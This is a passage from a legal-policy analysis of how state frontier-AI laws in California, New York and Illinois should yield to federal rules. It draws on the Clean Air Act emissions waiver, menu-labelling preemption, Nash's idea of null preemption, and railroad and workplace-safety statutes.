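A frontier model is closer to a power plant in the harm it might do. An attack using stolen weights could hurt people in any state, while the jobs and tax revenue stay mostly where the developer does business. By Glicksman and Levy's reasoning, a state with a large AI industry is likely to regulate too little, which supports a federal floor. California has such an industry and legislated first, so a large industry does not always keep a state from regulating.

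Neither analogy settles the matter for frontier models as a whole. The cost of letting states differ depends on the particular duty.

### Product duties and disclosure duties

A *product duty* governs how a developer trains, tests, secures or releases a model, while a *disclosure duty* governs what it reports to officials or the public. A developer can report the same incident to New York on the third day and to California on the fifteenth without changing the model. It cannot secure the weights differently for each state, because residents of both depend on the same set of weights.

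Different disclosure rules still burden companies, as data-breach laws show. Every state requires companies to tell people when criminals obtain their personal data, but the laws differ in what triggers a notice. *Comments to the US Justice Department Regarding State Laws* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, notes that some cover only unauthorized acquisition of data, while others also cover unauthorized use. ITIF wants a single federal rule that preempts the state laws.

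Sending an extra notice is easy, but it is harder to work out what each law requires while the company's staff are still trying to contain the breach. AI developers would face the same problem during an incident, though on a smaller scale, because they would report to a few state agencies, while a company that has lost customer data may have to notify millions of people under dozens of laws.

A strict disclosure rule in one state can also benefit people elsewhere at almost no cost to them, since anyone in Ohio can read the safety framework that a developer publishes for California. The House committee objected that, with cars, the whole country would pay for one region's benefit. That objection is weaker for disclosure, because the developer pays only once to publish.

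The three state laws consist mostly of disclosure duties, but some provisions lie near the line:

- Developers must follow the frameworks they publish. This governs their conduct, but because they choose the content, one framework can serve every state.
- Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. If another state adopted a different audit standard, developers might have to pay for two audits, which would cost much more than filing a second form.
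- New York's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. That was plainly a product duty, and legislators dropped it.

In August 2026, OpenAI proposed that California require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, which would add another product duty. A training run has no California portion to monitor separately, so the rule would in practice apply to the whole run, wherever it took place.

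Disclosure can change products indirectly, since a company that must publish its safety tests may run more of them, but it does not keep any developer out of a market. Frazier builds his theory on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Washington State refused to let a man run buses between Seattle and Portland because it thought existing services were sufficient. The Supreme Court struck down the restriction, partly because the state was deciding who could use its highways rather than how they could use them. The case therefore gives little support for striking down a duty to publish a framework or report an incident.

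### What follows for a yielding clause

A state can reasonably be strict about which federal disclosure rules it accepts in place of its own. If New York rejects a federal reporting rule because the federal deadline is too long, developers must file another report in New York, but nobody elsewhere gets a worse or more expensive model. The equivalence test that all three states use therefore suits incident reporting well.

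The same test would work badly for a product duty. If Illinois had its own rule for training models and rejected a federal rule as slightly weaker, developers would probably train every model to the Illinois standard. Legislators who write a product duty should be more willing to accept a federal standard that deals with the same danger, even if it is weaker in some respects. This would give Congress more influence over the state rule, including the power to replace a good standard with a mediocre one. Suspending the state duty, rather than repealing it, would limit the damage if Congress later repealed the federal standard.

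The Clean Air Act's aircraft provision suggests another way to reconcile uniformity with state power. *State standards and controls* allows a state to enforce an aircraft emission standard only if it is identical to the federal one. Engine makers have one standard to meet, and a state can still act against a violation that federal officials ignore. California's deemed-compliance clause works similarly for developers that choose the federal route, since breaking the federal standard then violates state law. This protects the public when federal enforcement is weak, but it doesn't help if the federal standard itself is too lenient.

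The distinction also affects how much of a state law a clause should cover. California and New York yield only on incident reporting, where duplicate filings are most burdensome and a federal report can most easily replace a state one. Illinois may yield its whole act, including the duty to publish a framework. Excusing a developer from publishing saves it little and could deprive the public of a useful document. It makes more sense to yield the audit requirement, because a second audit is expensive. Illinois legislators could have written a separate condition for each duty, so that a federal audit replaced the state audit but left the publication rules in force.

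Congress could divide frontier AI regulation in the same way, setting a ceiling on product duties and a floor for disclosure duties. Developers would then have one set of rules for building models, and states could still require faster reports or fuller publication. A deemed-compliance clause would still help developers avoid duplicate reports.

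## California's vehicle-emissions waiver

Under the Clean Air Act, only California can ask the EPA for a waiver to enforce its own emission standards for new vehicles. With a waiver, the federal government gives way to the state, which is the reverse of a yielding clause. However, California later wrote a yielding clause into its own vehicle rules, and that clause is the closest precedent for deemed compliance in the state AI laws. After a national agreement in 2009, the state accepted compliance with federal greenhouse gas limits as compliance with its own. When federal officials set out to weaken those limits in 2018, California amended the clause to accept only the earlier version.

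### How the waiver works

California regulated car pollution before the federal government did because Los Angeles had severe smog. It required controls on crankcase fumes, which leak from the engine block, starting with model year 1963, and limited tailpipe pollution starting with model year 1966. When Congress decided in 1967 to bar state vehicle emission standards, a House committee wanted the federal government to set any stricter rules for California. California's representatives persuaded the full House to let the state keep writing its own rules.

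Section 209(b), the result, never names California. It offers a waiver to any state that had adopted standards, other than crankcase standards, before March 30, 1966, and only California had. EPA (2022), in a decision on one of the state's waivers, explains that the agency must grant a request unless it makes one of three findings:

- California had no reasonable basis for deciding that its standards protect the public as well as the federal ones do;
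- California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions";
- the standards conflict with section 202(a), which in practice means that carmakers lack the time to develop the technology at a reasonable cost.

Opponents of a waiver must prove one of these grounds for denial. EPA may not refuse just because it thinks a stricter standard is bad policy. Section 209(b) is therefore more like the Illinois AI law, which requires its agency to accept a qualifying federal standard, than the California and New York laws, which only permit acceptance.

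#### Judging the standards as a package

Until 1977, California generally had to show that it needed standards stricter than the federal ones. This was a problem because reducing one pollutant could make another harder to control. California cared most about nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and would have accepted a looser carbon monoxide limit to reduce them.

Congress changed the test that year. According to the amendment history reprinted by CustomsMobile, a legal reference site, California now has to determine that its standards are "in the aggregate, at least as protective" as the federal ones. For model year 1980, the federal limits for cars were 7 grams of carbon monoxide and 2 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. California's carbon monoxide limit was weaker, at 9 grams, but its nitrogen oxides limit was twice as strict, at 1 gram. The state could defend the two limits together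 as better for its residents.

The state AI laws don't include the words "in the aggregate", so their officials have less clear authority to let a strong provision make up for a weak one. The officials also lack a common measure for comparing provisions. Scientists can estimate and compare how much illness different pollutants cause, but nobody has a similar way to compare two kinds of incident report.

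#### The federal rule that yields

Because of the 1977 test, a car that emitted 8 grams of carbon monoxide per mile in 1980 was legal under California's standard but illegal under the federal one. Congress resolved this conflict with section 209(b)(3) of the *Clean Air Act* (U.S. Congress, 1970), which treats compliance with California standards that have a waiver as compliance with the federal standards.

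The waiver works like a deemed-compliance clause in reverse, since a company that meets California's standards also satisfies the federal ones. As in the state AI clauses, the substitute must be at least as protective as the rule it replaces. Congress could do the same for frontier AI. A developer that reported an incident to New York within 72 hours could then satisfy a federal duty to report within 15 days, provided New York passed the report on.

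### How other states can copy California

Section 177, also added in 1977, lets other states adopt California's vehicle standards if they have federally approved plans for cleaning up polluted areas. CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), a document from the California Air Resources Board, which writes the state's vehicle rules, reprints the section in full. It sets three main conditions:

- the copying state's standards must be "identical to the California standards for which a waiver has been granted";
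- both states must adopt them at least two years before the model year begins;
- the copying state may not do anything that forces carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California car and the federal one.

By late 2018, twelve states and the District of Columbia had adopted California's standards. CARB expected these jurisdictions and California together to account for about a third of the national car market.

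Section 177 allows state regulation but limits the country to two sets of rules. The frontier AI laws have no such limit. New York and Illinois copied most of California's law and then changed parts of it. Under a similar rule for incident reporting, New York would have to choose between California's 15-day deadline and the federal one, instead of setting its own at 72 hours. Illinois could not have added an audit requirement. Companies would have fewer rules to follow, but California would be the only state able to try anything new.

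States that copy California's vehicle-emissions standards can enforce only those for which California has a waiver, so a federal decision against a waiver also prevents those states from enforcing the standard.

### California accepts federal compliance

In 2002 California passed the country's first law regulating greenhouse gases from cars, according to *California*, a reference page on the state's light-vehicle rules. CARB wrote standards that began with model year 2009 and asked EPA for a waiver. EPA refused on March 6, 2008, under President George W. Bush. It reasoned that because climate change is a global problem, it did not create "compelling and extraordinary" conditions in California as smog did. EPA reversed that decision in July 2009, under President Barack Obama.

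By then, California, the federal government and carmakers had made a deal. In May 2009 the Obama administration announced that federal agencies would set greenhouse gas and fuel economy standards for model years 2012 to 2016. California agreed to accept compliance with the federal program as compliance with its own rules, and carmakers agreed to drop their lawsuits against those rules.

California carried out its side through a clause much like those in the AI laws. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 1961.1*, a manufacturer could choose to show compliance with the state standard by showing compliance with the national program. It had to notify CARB's executive officer in writing before the model year started. It also had to send the state a copy of its federal compliance report, as New York's AI law requires for incident reports. A manufacturer that did not give the required notice had to meet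 the state standard.

#### The second agreement

The governments repeated the arrangement for model years 2017 to 2025. In a letter of July 28, 2011, CARB chair Mary Nichols promised that the board would accept the new federal standards if the agencies adopted them "substantially as proposed." The federal target was a fleet average of 54.5 miles per gallon. CARB adopted its own standards in January 2012 and later that year added the federal option, which it called "deemed to comply."

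The federal and state standards differed slightly. Federal rules counted an electric car as producing no emissions when it ran on electricity, while California counted emissions from generating the power. Federal rules also let manufacturers count each electric car as more than one car when calculating their averages. CARB acknowledged in 2012 that the federal program was "marginally less stringent". It accepted slightly smaller reductions in California because the federal standards would bring larger reductions across the country.

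California thus judged equivalence partly by results outside the state. An official applying SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, would have more trouble doing that, because the comparison under SB 53 is between a federal reporting standard and the state's own requirements. The word "substantially" might excuse a small shortfall, but it does not clearly allow the official to accept a weaker federal rule on the ground that the rule also covers incidents in other states that California's rule misses.

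By 2018 every carmaker was using the federal route to show compliance, according to CARB's *Updated Informative Digest*, even though California's own greenhouse gas standards were still in the code.

### The 2018 amendment

The federal program included a review of the limits for model years 2022 to 2025. EPA, CARB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel economy standards, studied the evidence together. On January 13, 2017, a week before Obama left office, EPA decided to keep the limits. In March, CARB resolved to keep accepting them.

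EPA withdrew its decision in April 2018, under President Donald Trump. That August, EPA and NHTSA proposed to freeze the limits at their 2020 level. The target for the smallest passenger cars had been due to fall from 166 grams of carbon dioxide per mile in 2020 to 131 by 2025. CARB estimated that under a freeze, California would lose about half of the benefit it expected from its own program.

#### What the clause already meant

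The 2012 clause referred to the national program "as adopted" by EPA and "as codified" in the Code of Federal Regulations. CARB and the carmakers disagreed about whether this meant the 2012 limits (a static reference) or whatever limits the federal code contained at any given time (a dynamic reference).

The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers argued for the dynamic reading. It cited EPA's 2011 account of the deal, which described California as accepting compliance with federal standards "even if amended after 2012". Another trade group, Global Automakers, argued that a reference to the federal code includes later amendments. It accused California of breaking its commitment to a single national program.

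CARB replied that its acceptance had always been conditional. Its 2012 resolution accepted the federal program "provided that" the expected greenhouse gas reductions "are maintained". CARB had also reserved the right to contest any federal decision that came out of the review, and it argued that this reservation would have made no sense if it had bound itself to accept the result.

CARB had the better case on what it had agreed to, but a weaker case that its amendment was only a clarification. EPA had publicly described the deal the opposite way, and CARB's best evidence was in resolutions and letters rather than in the clause itself. There would have been much less to argue about if CARB had written its condition into the regulation in 2012. The state AI laws avoid this mistake by stating the equivalence test in the statute.

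#### What the amendment did

The new text appears in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2018). For model years 2021 to 2025, it defined the national program as the federal rules "as last amended on October 25, 2016". It also made the federal option unavailable for those years if a final federal rule published after that date changed the program.

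The date in the amendment fixed which federal standard California accepted. The second provision ended the option automatically, without a vote or a finding by CARB, if federal officials changed that standard. Manufacturers would then have to meet the state's limits.

The provision was blunt because it covered any alteration of the program. The option would have closed even if EPA had made the limits stricter. CARB could have written "weakened" instead, but someone would then have had to decide whether a complicated set of changes weakened the program overall.

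CARB proposed the amendment on August 7, 2018, held a hearing on September 28, and put it into force on December 12. The process took about four months at an agency that already had expert staff and wanted to move quickly.

Under SB 53, developers could probably keep using a weakened federal reporting rule until California's Office of Emergency Services revoked its acceptance of the rule. The office could prevent this by copying CARB's second provision, so that its acceptance ends automatically when the federal rule changes. To keep minor corrections from ending acceptance, it could limit this to changes in deadlines, definitions of an incident, and who must report.

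#### Objections to acting early

In 2018, when the federal freeze was still a proposal, carmakers asked California to wait. The Alliance wanted the board to keep negotiating. Honda's representative, Robert Bienenfeld, said that if the amendment was as easy to reverse as a board member had said, it was "just as easily postponed for a few months."

CARB declined to wait, because carmakers plan production years ahead and the states that had copied California also needed time to decide what to do. It directed its staff to pursue any national program that would still meet the state's needs, and said it could restore the option if the governments reached a deal.

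The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, supported the goal but objected that the amendment was unnecessary, since the record already showed that the option was never meant to survive a serious weakening. CARB agreed about the record but noted that others read the text differently. That disagreement was a good reason to settle the meaning, given how much carmakers had to invest based on one reading or the other.

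#### The cost of returning to the state rule

Carmakers also complained that they could not simply switch back to California's standards, which differed from the federal ones in many details:

- Manufacturers earned credits for beating the federal limits, but could not transfer them to the state program.
- California required cars to meet its limits for 150,000 miles, while the federal requirement ran to 120,000.
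- California gave credit for some fuel-saving technologies only if a manufacturer fitted them to at least 10% of its vehicles.
- Some air-conditioning and emissions tests differed, so manufacturers might have to run both.

CARB answered that its standards had been in the code since 2012 and that a company that wanted state credits could have chosen the state program earlier. It also pointed out that when EPA granted the 2013 waiver, the agency found that opponents had not shown the state standards would be infeasible without the federal option.

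These are fair answers in law, but the complaint shows what can happen to a state rule that every company has stopped using. If all developers reported AI incidents through a federal route for five years, California's reporting form could fall out of date and its staff could lose practice in reading the reports. A state that wants its rule as a fallback has to maintain it, for example by testing the reporting channel each year and revising its form whenever the federal one changes.

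### When the fallback was missing

On September 27, 2019, EPA and NHTSA (2019) published a final rule withdrawing the part of California's 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles. NHTSA separately declared that federal fuel economy law preempted such state rules. California and other states sued. Section 209(b) does not set out a procedure for revoking a waiver.

In April 2020 the two agencies replaced the planned limits with ones that tightened by only 1.5% a year. This changed the national program, so under California's 2018 amendment manufacturers could no longer comply with the state's standards by meeting the federal ones. The amendment had worked as designed, but California could no longer enforce its own standards without a waiver.

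California turned instead to contracts, which it completed in August 2020 with BMW, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo. The companies promised to cut emissions by about 3.7% a year, compared with roughly 4.7% under the Obama-era limits, according to CalMatters (2020), a California news organization. They would also get extra credit for selling zero-emission vehicles. Daniel Sperling, a CARB member, said the deal, unlike the earlier standards, did not count power plant emissions against those credits. In effect, the companies got one more year to reach the original targets. Other large carmakers, including General Motors and Toyota, did not sign and for a time supported the Trump administration in court.

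EPA restored the waiver in March 2022, under President Joe Biden. Opponents sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them in 2024. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that fuel producers could sue but did not decide whether the waiver was lawful.

The same thing could happen to an AI law. Suppose California accepts a federal reporting rule, and Congress later weakens that rule while barring states from requiring incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services would have to revoke its acceptance, but California could not enforce its own rule instead. Deemed-compliance clauses protect the public against a weaker federal standard only while the state can still regulate.

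### From the 2025 resolutions to late 2026

The next challenge came from Congress. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent federal regulation with a resolution that needs only a simple majority in each chamber, rather than the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. If the president signs the resolution, the agency may not issue a substantially similar regulation unless a new law authorizes it.

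In 2025 EPA sent Congress three waiver decisions from the Biden years as if they were regulations. The waivers covered California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, its requirements for zero-emission trucks, and its limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian both concluded that waivers did not qualify as regulations. Congress passed resolutions to overturn them anyway, and Trump signed all three on June 12, 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day.

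Republicans had a more direct route. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* describes a March 2025 bill that would have canceled existing waivers and denied pending requests. Unlike the resolutions, such a bill could have been filibustered in the Senate.

California put its rules on hold without abandoning them. CARB (2025) told manufacturers in August that the federal actions had created "unprecedented uncertainty", but that it would keep processing applications to certify vehicles under its standards. Under later CARB draft text for truck rules, the state's requirements would apply again if a court found the resolutions invalid or the waivers still in effect.

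In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its own greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. Columbia Law School's *GHG Mitigation under the Clean Air Act* records that the repeal reached back to model year 2012. In May EPA proposed delaying newer limits on other pollutants by two years. In the litigation over the repeal, carmakers have opposed reinstating the old limits. *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards* (Guillén, June 2026) reports that they warned of "drastic actions", including restricting sales of gasoline cars.

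The repeal shows how a dynamic clause can fail. If California had accepted whatever federal greenhouse gas program existed, a carmaker might have argued in 2026 that it met the state standard because there was no federal limit to comply with. The federal option only ran through model year 2025, so the question had little practical importance by then, but it could arise under an AI clause with no end date. The repeal also did not free other states to set their own limits, since the ban in section 209(a) applies whether or not a federal standard exists.

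#### The second round of referrals

In June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including one from 2009. They covered cars, trucks, and lawn and garden equipment. California argued that waivers were not regulations, and on September 2 Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal district court in Washington, issued a preliminary injunction against EPA. Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, quotes her as writing that the agency "cannot say one thing to Congress while ignoring any consequence" of reclassifying the waivers. For example, a regulation normally cannot take effect until the agency has sent it to Congress, so if the 2009 waiver had been a regulation, it would seem never to have been valid.

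The administration appealed on September 15. By then Howell had also declared EPA's referral of California's rules on ocean-going vessels and harbor craft improper, according to *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). On November 4 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and other Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the September 2 ruling. Officials said the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers under its fast-track rules, Shepardson (2026) reported that day in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*.

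| Rules | Federal action | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's newest car and truck standards | Congress passed three resolutions against their waivers in 2025 | California cannot enforce them; its lawsuit is pending |
| Four more waivers, for cars, trucks and garden equipment | EPA sent them to Congress in June 2026 | Congress has not repealed them; EPA's appeal is pending |
| California's vessel and harbor-craft rules | EPA sent them to Congress in July 2026 | A judge has declared the referral improper |
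| Federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles | EPA repealed them in February 2026 | Litigation over the repeal continues |

### Did federal standards follow California's?

In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington said Congress intended to let California act as "a kind of laboratory for innovation" in vehicle standards. Four times, the federal government adopted limits that California already had or began regulating a pollutant after California did.

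| Subject | California | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| First tailpipe limits: 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5% carbon monoxide | Model year 1966 | Model year 1968, for most engines |
| Nitrogen oxides from cars: 0.4 grams per mile | Phased in from model year 1989 | Phased in from model year 1994 |
| Greenhouse gases | Law passed in 2002; limits from model year 2009 | Limits from model year 2012 |
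| Smog-forming gases: fleet average of 0.03 grams per mile by 2025 | Adopted in 2012 | Adopted in 2014 |

The matching numbers suggest that federal officials borrowed from California, but they do not prove that the federal limits would have been weaker or later without California's. The evidence is hardest to interpret for greenhouse gases. California's law pressured carmakers to accept a national deal in 2009, but EPA already had to consider regulating these gases because the Supreme Court had held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that the Clean Air Act covers them.

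Federal policy has also influenced California's. Oregon had adopted California's rules, and its Department of Environmental Quality notes that California changed its standards in 2015 to align them more closely with the 2014 federal standards. In 1970, Congress led by requiring 90% cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from cars by 1975. When carmakers got an extension, EPA set a 1975 limit of 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile for most of the country and 9 grams for California. The stricter limit let the industry introduce catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, in a smaller market.

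The 1975 limits are better evidence for the laboratory argument than the matching numbers, because federal officials deliberately used California to try out a technology. A state AI law could provide a similar trial. If developers file useful reports under New York's 72-hour deadline, Congress will know that companies can meet it. But the history of car emissions rules gives no reason to expect that Congress would then keep the standard. The federal greenhouse gas limits that followed California's lasted from model year 2012 until their repeal in 2026.

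### How far the precedent carries over to AI

One objection to using the waiver as a model for combining state and federal rules is that it is too unstable. California's power to regulate greenhouse gases from cars has depended on who was president. The EPA refused the waiver in 2008, granted it in 2009, withdrew it in 2019 and restored it in 2022. Carmakers need several years to develop a vehicle, so a rule that may change after each election is a serious burden even for a company willing to meet the stricter version.

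A deemed-compliance clause is in one respect less exposed to federal policy changes than the emissions waiver, because California does not need a federal agency's permission to require AI incident reports and its own officials decide whether to accept a federal substitute. But unless the state accepts only the version in force on a specific date, the substitute's content can still change with each administration, as the greenhouse gas limits did.

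Another objection is that Congress trusted California because of its record, and no state has comparable experience with frontier AI. California had studied smog for two decades before 1967 and had set vehicle standards before the federal government did. It had also created a specialized agency, whose successor, CARB, could judge in 2012 how far the federal and state programs differed. California's AI incident reports go to an emergency office, and its frontier AI law had been in force for less than a year by December 2026.

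This is a good reason not to give one state the special status that California has for cars. It is a weaker reason to reject yielding clauses, because comparing two reporting rules takes much less expertise than setting emission limits. The officials who compare them will still need to understand what would be lost if the federal rule left out a category of incident. They could consult outside experts before accepting a federal rule, just as CARB invited written comments and held a hearing before changing its own.

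The most important difference is the source of the state's power. Federal law bars California from enforcing its own vehicle standards until EPA grants a waiver. States can already regulate AI except where federal law preempts them, so a yielding clause is a limit they place on themselves. In 2009, California's promise to accept federal compliance was of little value to carmakers until the state won its waiver. The three AI states can already offer developers relief from duplicate reports, and they keep the power to refuse that relief unless Congress passes a preemptive law.

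## When the state rule should end

California amended its vehicle rules in 2018 because federal officials were about to weaken a standard that carmakers already had to meet. A state that writes a yielding clause before any federal rule exists must first decide when its own rule should give way. Congress can pass a law years before companies have to obey it. A state rule that ends too early leaves developers with no duty until the federal requirements take effect, while one that ends too late makes them follow two sets of rules.

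### Four possible triggers

A legislature could tie the end of its rule to any of these events:

- Congress passes a law. The date is easy to prove, but a statute that tells an agency to write rules may require nothing of developers until the agency has written them.
- The agency publishes its final rules. State officials can then compare the federal duties with their own. However, companies usually get months or years to comply, and a court may strike the rules down in that time.
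- Federal enforcement begins. On paper this leaves no gap, but the state rule would end even if the federal agency had no staff to enforce its own.
- A state official finds that the federal rule works. This protects the public best, but an official who never gets around to the finding can keep duplicate duties in place indefinitely.

Catastrophic AI incidents are too rare to be a useful measure, so a legislature deciding whether to end the state rule would have to rely on things officials can check within a year or two, such as whether developers have filed reports with the federal agency and whether the agency has followed up on late or incomplete ones.

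Vague wording can leave it unclear which event ends a state law. SB 3444, the failed Illinois liability bill, did not define its "overlapping requirements" test, so a federal statute passed in 2027 with duties starting in 2029 could have ended the state act in either year.

### A dated example

Suppose Congress passes a frontier AI law on March 1, 2027. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, leaves the details to a federal agency, and preempts no state law. The agency has 18 months to write its rules, and enforcement begins a year after that. If the agency meets its deadline, it publishes the rules on September 1, 2028, and they bind developers from September 1, 2029.

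Then, in March 2031, a new administration makes the federal reports voluntary. The table shows what would happen to a state reporting rule under each kind of clause.

| Clause | State rule ends | Time with no enforceable rule before September 2029 | Is there a state rule after March 2031? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repeal when Congress passes a law | March 1, 2027 | 30 months | No |
| Self-repeal when final rules appear | September 1, 2028 | 12 months | No |
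| Self-repeal when enforcement begins | September 1, 2029 | None | No |
| Self-repeal on a finding that takes two years | September 1, 2031, unless the official declines to make the finding | None | Yes, because the official has not yet made the finding |
| Deemed compliance | Never | None | Yes |

The 30 months matter if something goes wrong during them. Suppose a developer loses control of a model in January 2028 and someone dies. Under a deemed-compliance clause, the developer would still have to report the incident to the state, but if the state law had repealed itself when the federal law was enacted, it would not have to report to anyone.

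Under a deemed-compliance clause, a state agency could create a gap in regulation by accepting the federal rule too soon. If the agency designated the rule in October 2028, a developer could choose the federal route and argue that it was complying with a rule that required nothing until September 2029. The agency can prevent this by making its designation take effect on the day the federal duties begin.

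Self-repeal at the start of enforcement works as well as deemed compliance until 2031. After that, the legislature would have to pass its law again, and general rules of interpretation in two of the three states discourage courts from reviving a lapsed law. FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* reprints the state's rule that repealing a repealing statute does not revive the original "without express words". New York State Senate's *Effect of the repeal of a repealing statute* gives a similar rule. Both rules concern one state statute that repeals another, so they would not strictly govern a law that ended because of federal action, but a court would probably still expect express words to revive it.

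California legislators can keep a law with a sunset date in force by passing an extension before that date, which they know in advance. If the law instead repeals itself when a federal standard is enacted, they might have only the few days between a vote in Congress and the president's signature to act.

A legislature that wants its rule to return automatically can suspend the rule instead of ending it. For example, the law could provide that its reporting duty "does not apply while a federal rule requires such reports and is enforceable", and that the duty returns 90 days after either condition fails. The 90 days would give developers time to restore their state reporting process.

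### Calorie labels from 2008 to 2018

The example assumes that the federal agency meets its deadline. After Congress required calorie labels on restaurant menus, more than eight years passed before companies had to comply.

California passed its own menu labeling law first. The governor signed the California Legislature's *SB-1420 Food facilities* (2008) on September 30, 2008. Its main requirement, which took effect in January 2011, was that chains with at least 20 locations in the state show calories on menus and menu boards. San Francisco and Santa Clara repealed their own labeling ordinances because the state had acted, as Fast Casual's *California cities repeal menu ordinances in light of state law* (2008) reported.

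Congress followed on March 23, 2010, with the Affordable Care Act, which required labeling at chains with 20 or more locations nationwide. The act preempted state and local requirements that were not identical to the federal ones. It gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a year to propose rules but set no deadline for finishing them. The industry expected the final version in late 2011. The agency published it in December 2014 and then postponed compliance several times, until May 7, 2018.

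The California law stayed in force after Congress acted, until the legislature repealed it with a new act, California Legislature's *Food facilities* (2011). This suggests that the 2008 law had no self-repeal clause. Under the new act, chains would have to follow the federal requirements or face state fines of $50 to $2,500. The repeal took effect in January 2012, but the replacement would operate "only on and after the compliance date" in the federal regulation.

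As a result, chains in California had no enforceable state duty to post calories for almost five years. The law firm Paul Hastings said the new state rule was delayed until the federal date, which by then was December 2016. The FDA later moved that date twice more, so it was unclear whether the state duty had started in December 2016 or had moved with the federal date.

Legislators may have lost little by repealing the 2008 rule early, because federal law had probably already preempted it for most of the chains it covered. Still, they could have kept it until the federal rule began and let a court decide whether Congress had displaced it. San Francisco and Santa Clara had already replaced their own rules with the state rule, which the state then replaced with a federal rule that did not yet bind anyone.

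New York City kept its 2008 rule and in 2017 prepared to enforce an updated version modeled on the federal one. Restaurant, convenience store and supermarket groups sued, and the federal government supported them, arguing that a rule with an earlier start date was not identical to the federal rule. The city agreed to wait until May 2018.

California still has its replacement menu labeling rule, which conforms to the federal one, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Retail Menu Labeling and Nutritional Information Requirements*. State and local officials can therefore punish violations that federal officials ignore. But because the state act adopts the federal regulations by reference, California would have no standard of its own if the FDA withdrew them.

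If a federal AI law took effect as slowly as the calorie rule did, a statute passed in March 2027 would not bind developers until the spring of 2035. A state law that repealed itself when the federal statute passed would then leave a gap of eight years instead of 30 months.

### Null preemption

New York City could not enforce its updated rule in 2017, although no federal rule yet bound restaurants. In *Null Preemption*, Emory law professor Jonathan Nash uses the term "null preemption" for situations like this, where the federal government preempts state law without setting a standard of its own.

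Congress sometimes intends to leave an issue without state or federal rules. In other cases, an agency has the power to write rules but hasn't finished them. After passengers spent hours stuck on planes in New York, the state passed a law requiring airlines to provide food, water and working toilets during long delays on the ground. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that federal law preempted it. The Department of Transportation's rule on such delays took effect in 2010, so for two years neither a state law nor a federal rule on these delays protected passengers.

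Null preemption can also arise when Congress preempts more than it regulates. A federal bill might bar states from regulating the development of any AI model but impose duties only on the largest developers. Smaller companies would then face neither state nor federal rules on how they train their models.

Nash accepts that having no regulation is sometimes best, but he argues that deciding not to regulate is different from forbidding fifty states to do so. A state may weigh costs and benefits differently or prefer more caution, and the federal government would need to be very confident that the state is wrong before overriding it. He thinks such a ban is justified only in rare cases, such as when state rules would impose heavy costs on other states and a national rule would cost more than it was worth.

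Someone who thinks frontier AI poses little catastrophic risk could argue that state AI laws meet that test. The argument is weaker for duties to publish or report, which burden people in other states very little. Either way, Nash would rather have Congress make such a choice openly than have it result from an agency's delay.

He suggests several ways for Congress to prevent accidental gaps:

- It can give the agency a deadline and let private citizens sue if the agency misses it. Courts have ordered the EPA to issue overdue pollution rules in such suits.
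- It can write a strict rule that applies automatically unless the agency replaces it in time, known as a *regulatory hammer*. In 1984 Congress used one to ban certain wastes from landfills unless the EPA set out when companies could safely use them.
- It can delay preemption until the agency has issued its own rules.

A hammer provision for AI could require developers, starting in September 2028, to report incidents to the federal agency within 72 hours if the agency had not finished its own rule. This would give developers a reason to want the rule finished on time.

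An agency can sometimes prevent a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 preempted state boat safety rules that were not identical to federal ones, before the federal government had written any. The day after the president signed it, the secretary of transportation exempted all existing state laws. The solution in Nash's example depended on an official who had the power to exempt state laws and was willing to use it.

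### Federal laws that let states act until a federal rule arrives

Congress has already built the third of Nash's remedies, delayed preemption, into several older statutes.

#### Railroads

*Preemption*, the railroad safety provision of the U.S. Code, lets a state adopt or keep a safety rule "until" the secretary of transportation issues a regulation "covering the subject matter of the State requirement." Passing the statute therefore did not displace any state rules by itself. Each federal regulation displaces only the state rules on its own subject.

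The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *CSX Transp., Inc. v. Easterwood* (1993) shows how narrowly federal rules can displace state law. A train killed a truck driver at a crossing in Georgia, and his widow sued the railroad under state law, arguing that the train had been going too fast and that the crossing lacked proper warning devices. The Court rejected the speed claim because federal regulations set maximum speeds for each class of track. It allowed the other claim because no federal regulation covered the warning devices at that crossing.

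A frontier AI statute could displace state rules only on subjects that a federal rule covers. State incident reporting requirements would then end once a federal reporting rule took effect, while state duties to publish safety frameworks would continue. If an agency withdrew its rule, states could argue that nothing covered the subject and that their own rules applied again. This approach would help keep regulation continuous, but companies would be somewhat less certain which rules applied and would have to litigate what "covering" meant, as railroads have done for decades.

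#### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets states regulate any workplace hazard for which no federal standard is in effect. Once a federal standard takes effect, a state that wants to keep regulating the same hazard must obtain federal approval for its own program. During the initial changeover, the Labor Department could let states keep enforcing their existing standards while it considered their proposed programs, but for no more than two years after the act became law.

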